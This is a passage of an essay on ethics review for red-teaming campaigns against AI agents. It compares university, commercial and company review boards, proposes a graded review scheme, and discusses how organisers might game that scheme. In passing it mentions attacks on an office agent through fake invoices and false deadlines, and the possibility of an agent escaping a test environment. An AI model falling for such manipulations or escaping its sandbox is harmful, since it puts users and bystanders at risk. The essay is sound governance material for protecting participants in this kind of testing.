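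Contest organisers could remove this uncertainty in one sentence by naming the board that reviewed the campaign or, like Zhang and colleagues, stating why they believe it had no human subjects. Readers would then know the reason and could disagree with it.

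## What form should ethics review take?

Naming the board that reviewed a campaign helps readers only if they also know who sat on it and what it could have stopped. Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions, published in 2014, involved a university with an ethics board, but apparently nobody consulted the board until after users had seen the altered news feeds.

### Facebook's experiment and the committee that followed

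Users who saw fewer negative posts then wrote slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a chapter in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics objected to the lack of proper consent and complained that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics.

A university spokesperson told The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that the two researchers with Cornell ties took part in early discussions and analysed the results but did not collect the data. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, presumed that the data already existed when the researchers applied to Cornell's board, Retraction Watch reports. If so, the board was too late to protect the users and could decide only whether the two researchers might analyse the data.

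That October, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, wrote that the study would have benefited from review by "a wider and more senior group of people" (quoted in Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study*, 2014). Facebook then set up a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff. The panel would examine collaborations with academics and studies of particular groups or deeply personal subjects such as emotions.

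*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes the company's process as of 2016. An employee proposes a study to a research lead trained in ethics, who can quickly approve routine work such as changing the colour of a button. The research lead sends more sensitive proposals to a group of five experts, and the study starts only if all five agree. Each expert can therefore veto a study, but only if the research lead sends it to the group. The group often consults other experts, including some from outside Facebook, but Jackman describes them only as advisers. She gives no figures on how many proposals the group changed or refused, so outsiders can't tell how often its members use their veto.

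The law professor Ryan Calo had proposed something similar before the scandal. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013), he suggested that companies that study consumers on a large scale each create a small committee of employees with varied training, such as law and engineering. The committee would fast-track projects clearly meant to benefit consumers and examine others more closely, such as a study of how many advertisements cinema audiences will sit through before demanding a refund. He thought university-style review would not suit companies because they have to move fast and keep trade secrets. He admitted that his scheme would be "rife with opportunities to pervert and game the system". He also suggested that regulators might offer some legal protection to companies whose boards are robust and transparent enough, which could reduce that problem by giving companies a reason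 to let outsiders check their boards.

### Who could review a campaign?

The table compares the main candidates. The times are rough, because boards of the same kind differ a great deal.

| Reviewer | Who decides | What it can stop | Speed | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University board | At least five people, including a scientist, a non-scientist and an outsider | Recruitment and data collection | Often monthly deadlines, faster for low-risk studies | The university and federal regulators |
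| Commercial board | Similar membership | The same, once the organiser submits the study | Usually faster than a university | Regulators, and the clients who pay it |
| Company committee | Employees, outside academics or both | Whatever management lets it stop | Days or weeks | Management |
| Conference ethics committee | Researchers in the field | Publication | After the campaign | The conference |
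| Stanford's funding panel | Academics from several disciplines | The release of a grant | One to two weeks | The university and the funder |
| Written authorisation and rules of engagement | The system's owner and the testers | Any attack outside the agreed limits | As fast as the parties can sign | The owner |

University boards are the most independent of these, and they can handle red teaming. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) asked people to provoke language models into producing stereotypes about their own educational backgrounds. The board at KAIST, a South Korean university, approved a plan that the researchers prepared with a counselling psychologist. The researchers screened applicants with a trauma questionnaire, turned away those at risk and gave them details of counselling services. Participants agreed in advance that they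 might see offensive content, and confirmed this after a researcher explained the form aloud. An organiser without a university board could copy most of these steps.

When a campaign involves several universities, they can sometimes share a review board. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), ten universities relied on the University of Michigan's board, while eight others reviewed the trial themselves. Sharing saved ten reviews, but nine were still needed.

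A company without its own ethics board can hire a commercial one. OpenAI and MIT obtained approval from the commercial board WCG for their joint experiment on chatbots and loneliness, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Participants explicitly agreed to have their individual data analyzed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) adds that they consented to the researchers obtaining their conversations, and that OpenAI removed any personal details before passing the conversations to MIT. A leading AI developer could likewise submit a red-teaming campaign with role-players to an outside board.

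One worry about commercial boards is that they depend on fees from the organisations they review. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office tested three such boards by sending them a plan to try a fictitious surgical gel on patients. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. The boards were themselves unwitting targets, and the test found a weakness that a questionnaire would probably have missed.

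Google DeepMind has an internal ethics committee whose chair and members are academics from outside the company, as Koster, Pîslar and colleagues explain in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024). The committee approved their study, in which 4,952 people recruited online played a game about sharing resources. It also gave a favourable opinion on *Recourse for reclamation* (2024), a pilot study whose 30 volunteers came from DeepMind's internal messaging channels. Outside members are especially useful when the participants are employees, who may not want to complain to a colleague. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees who red-team may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaking a nondisclosure agreement, so they need a direct way to reach a committee member.

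Microsoft Research has had an ethics programme since 2013 and a board registered with the US government since 2017. The programme serves Microsoft teams doing academic research, so a product team that red-teams its own agent may fall outside it. Anthropic's pilot scheme gave outside researchers only aggregated data about how people use Claude, after the same legal and privacy review as its internal work, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*. Such a review protects users' data but isn't designed to detect harm to red-teamers, such as poor sleep.

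Conference review usually comes too late, as in the Linux study, where the patches had already gone out. Conference checklists also rely on researchers to classify their own work. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two unpaid colleagues from the same laboratory rated a model's outputs, and the researchers marked ethics approval as not applicable because they considered review unnecessary. The task was probably harmless, but an organiser with a riskier study could give the same answer. By contrast, *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of people competing against AI in cyber defence, reports expedited approval from the Rutgers University board and consent from every participant.

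Security testers' own safeguards are the owner's written permission and the rules of engagement, which include a contact to call if something breaks. These let people stop an attack within minutes, which no ethics board can do. They work less well when the owner's authority is in doubt. In 2019 Iowa's court administration hired two testers to try to break into courthouses, and a county sheriff arrested them inside one despite their letter of authorisation. Prosecutors dropped the charges some months later. In a campaign against an agent, the owner of a mail server can permit attacks on the server but can't consent on behalf of the people whose emails are on it. Every campaign needs these documents, but they can't replace a review of its effects on people.

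### Stanford's experiment with funding

Since 2020, a Stanford University panel called the Ethics and Society Review has considered how projects might harm society. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021) that researchers can't receive money from participating grant programmes until they have completed the process. The researchers describe the main risks and how they will reduce them, and at least two academics respond, one from the project's broad field and one from another. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this takes one to two weeks.

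In the first year the panel considered 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. The panel may have solved the problems, or it may have been too lenient. One case in *ESR* suggests some leniency. Researchers developing a way to detect stress at work promised to take privacy seriously, without saying how. After the panel pressed them, they agreed to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper. These explanations may influence other engineers, but they won't stop an employer from using the technology to watch its staff.

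Researchers liked the process. All those from the small projects who answered a survey were willing to go through it again, and some researchers had applied to the programme because of the ethics process. Of the survey respondents, 58 per cent said it had influenced their design, though with so few answers the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 per cent. Twelve of the 35 projects did not reply, and if the panel influenced none of those, the share falls to about two in five. Nobody measured whether the design changes prevented any harm.

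By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. The most common risks were bias, in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61 per cent. The panel leaves risks to participants to the ordinary board, so a red-teaming campaign at Stanford could need review by both.

For a company, the most useful part of the scheme is its control over funding, because a manager in a hurry can ignore advice more easily than a lack of money. In the example campaign, the red-teamers cost $80,000 before bonuses, and the finance department could refuse to release that sum until the reviewers had finished.

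### The case against review

Delaying a campaign for ethics review can hurt more people than the review protects. Suppose an office agent already on sale has an unknown flaw that lets criminals steal from three customers a week. If the campaign that would find the flaw starts four weeks late because the organiser is waiting for a board, criminals steal from another 12 customers. The board's review might spare ten role-players an unpleasant fortnight.

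That is a strong argument against making every campaign wait for a monthly meeting, but review can be faster. Stanford's panel takes one or two weeks. In a report on a project by Britain's Health Research Authority, Hopkins Van Mil (2022) write that ethics committees reviewed COVID-19 treatments and vaccines in record time "without cutting corners". The authority oversees those committees, so this is partly a judgement on its own work. Few campaigns will also get the priority that a vaccine did. Britain's health research committees have ordinarily had up to 60 days, which would be far too slow for an agent already in use.

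Organisers can avoid much of the delay by applying for review while they are still writing scenarios and recruiting. They can also start with tests in a sealed simulation, which put few people at risk. If a company already knows about a serious flaw, it can repair the agent or take it off sale without asking an ethics board for approval.

Ethics boards may lack the security knowledge to review a red-teaming campaign. The Minnesota board that cleared the Linux study had received too little detail to judge it, and its members might not have known what to ask for. McKee warns that review committees may not know what the newest models can do, and recommends also seeking informal advice from other researchers. A board that has never seen an agent escape from a test could approve a plan just because it is described as a simulation. Many security specialists, in turn, have never debriefed a participant.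 Stanford's practice of pairing someone from the field with someone from outside it is a simple way to address both gaps. For a campaign, one reviewer should have run security tests and another should have run studies with people.

Critics also say that review produces paperwork that protects institutions better than participants. A former member of Boston College's board writes in the *Introduction for Regulating Human Research* that boards make ethical judgements but also have the less glamorous job of managing compliance with federal regulations. Bernstein and colleagues warn that compliance can become only for show. John Noble, a retired researcher quoted in Relias Media's *Special Report*, thought during the Facebook dispute that a system built on a 1970s model had become worn and unwieldy.

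The paperwork can also put people off. Minerva University's *Review categories* page refers students who are considering a study that needs review to an appendix titled "Are You SURE Human Subjects Research is the Best Use of Your Time?" The advice is honest, but a student who follows it may drop a good project. There is little evidence to counter this complaint, because the harm that boards prevent is much harder to assess than the forms they require. An organiser can at least keep its forms short and publish how many campaigns its reviewers changed or refused and how many participants later complained.

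The historian Zachary Schrag made the most thorough case against overreach in ethics review in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010). He argued that officials wrote the rules for medical and psychological experiments, then extended them to social scientists without properly consulting them or showing that their work did comparable harm. Boards ended up supervising historians who interviewed willing adults about the past. The US government later accepted part of this argument, and since 2018 the Common Rule has excluded oral history and journalism from its definition of research.

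Schrag's argument applies to many red-teaming contests. If informed adults spend an evening trying to make a simulated shopping agent buy the wrong shoes, a committee has nothing useful to add. Requiring its approval would waste time, teach organisers to treat ethics as a formality, and penalise those who are open about their work. In 2014 the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues warned in *Nature* that misjudged criticism of Facebook's experiment would drive similar ones underground. Schrag's argument is much weaker for a campaign with live email, which can harm people who never volunteered.

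### A graded scheme

Matching the review to the risk answers most of these objections, and it is already common. The University of Oxford's *Research Ethics Policy* (2026) calls for scrutiny "at a level appropriate to potential foreseeable risks", and both Facebook and Calo had a fast route for routine work. The scheme below adapts the idea to red teaming. It is one untested option, and its deadlines are targets.

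| | Checklist | Quick expert review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Informed adults attack a sealed simulation | The campaign involves distressing material or deception | The campaign involves live tools, unwitting targets or vulnerable people |
| Who decides | The campaign's leader, with a check by someone outside the team | Two people outside the team, one who knows security and one who knows research with people | A university or commercial board, or a company committee with an outside chair, advised by a security specialist |
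| Target time | One day | Five working days | Four weeks |
| What they can stop | The start of the campaign | Recruitment, or any single scenario | The budget, and the campaign at any point |

A campaign that meets the conditions for more than one level gets the strictest of them. If the law or a university's policy requires a board's approval, the organiser still has to get it, regardless of the campaign's level in the table.

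Two studies that boards have already considered show how the levels would work. For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), researchers at the University of Glasgow secretly manipulated one search result to see whether participants would notice. They used a closed prototype and explained the manipulation at the end of the task, and nobody expressed distress. This study would get a quick review. The KAIST study would get a full review because it recruited people to provoke insults about themselves, and some applicants were at risk of reliving a trauma.

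The levels would not always match the legal categories. In four experiments that MIT's committee declared exempt, a chatbot tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026). Sensibly, the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone who had heard the false arguments received a correction before leaving. Under the graded scheme, two reviewers would also have read the correction beforehand, because a poor one could leave people with a new false belief.

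### Three versions of the example campaign

In the mildest version, the 40 red-teamers attack a copy of the office agent with an invented mailbox. They use fake invoices and false deadlines, and no role-players take part. The checklist covers whether everyone is an adult who has signed the consent form, whether they can stop without losing pay, and whether any message can leave the simulation. A colleague from another team tests the last point by trying to send a message out. If the message doesn't get out, the campaign can start the next morning.

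A second version keeps the simulation and adds the ten role-players, who know that the company may stage problems but not which ones. This is close to deception, though it may not qualify as such, so two reviewers should read what the company plans to tell the role-players. The reviewers would probably ask how soon someone will explain a vanished meeting to a role-player who is blaming herself. They might also remove a scenario in which a red-teamer pretends to be suicidal, or limit it to people who have opted in.

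The original campaign needs a full review because the agent has a live email account. It would still need one if staff checked outgoing mail to strangers, since the check can fail. The board would want to see how the check works, who can disconnect the agent at night, and how the company will find and compensate anyone the agent contacts by mistake. The board might approve a narrower plan in which real email can come in but only role-players and hired correspondents receive replies.

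The company could run both versions. It could submit the live campaign to the board on the first day and start the sealed test on the second. The sealed test would end after two weeks, about two weeks before the board's deadline. By the time the live test began, the company would have repaired some of the flaws, so fewer attacks would reach anyone.

### How organisers could game the grading

The easiest way to game the checklist is to call a test sealed when nobody has checked. An organiser can also do this honestly, as Anthropic did when it mistakenly believed that its hacking tests had no internet access. The checklist therefore needs a record of a failed attempt to get out of the test environment, with the name of the person who made it.

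Organisers can also use terms that understate the risks, calling role-players "beta testers", deception "incomplete information", and graphic threats "sensitive content". Reviewers should therefore read the actual recruitment message and a few of the worst sample attacks, which take ten minutes to read and are harder to disguise than a summary.

Splitting a campaign is harder to police because it is sometimes a good idea. A company can reasonably test in a simulation while it waits for the board, but it is avoiding review if it sends the simulation through the checklist and then connects a live account as a separate "integration test". Reviewers can tell the difference if they see the whole plan at the start. The campaign should also go back to them if it adds a new tool, type of participant or type of distressing material, even halfway through.

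The 2009 test with the invented gel suggests that an organiser that dislikes one board's answer could try another, so it should have to disclose earlier refusals. Companies can also fill a committee with people who want the project to go ahead. Under Cambridge Judge Business School's *CBR Research Ethics Policy* (2022), researchers at one centre assess their own projects first, and difficult cases go to the centre's executive committee. That may work well among academics studying business surveys, but in a company, the executives who decide whether to approve a campaign may have promised customers a launch date.

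Random audits would help with campaigns whose review ends at the checklist. If an outsider examines one in ten of these campaigns, an organiser that mislabels six has a 47 per cent chance of having at least one examined. This deters only organisers who would lose something if caught, such as a sponsor's support or a conference's acceptance of their paper.

Even a well-meaning organiser may distort the scheme by dropping the live account just to avoid a four-week wait. This would make the participants and strangers safer, but the company in the example campaign had found that simulated accounts miss too many weaknesses, which its customers would then encounter. If many organisers do this, the full review is probably too slow and needs more reviewers or more frequent meetings.
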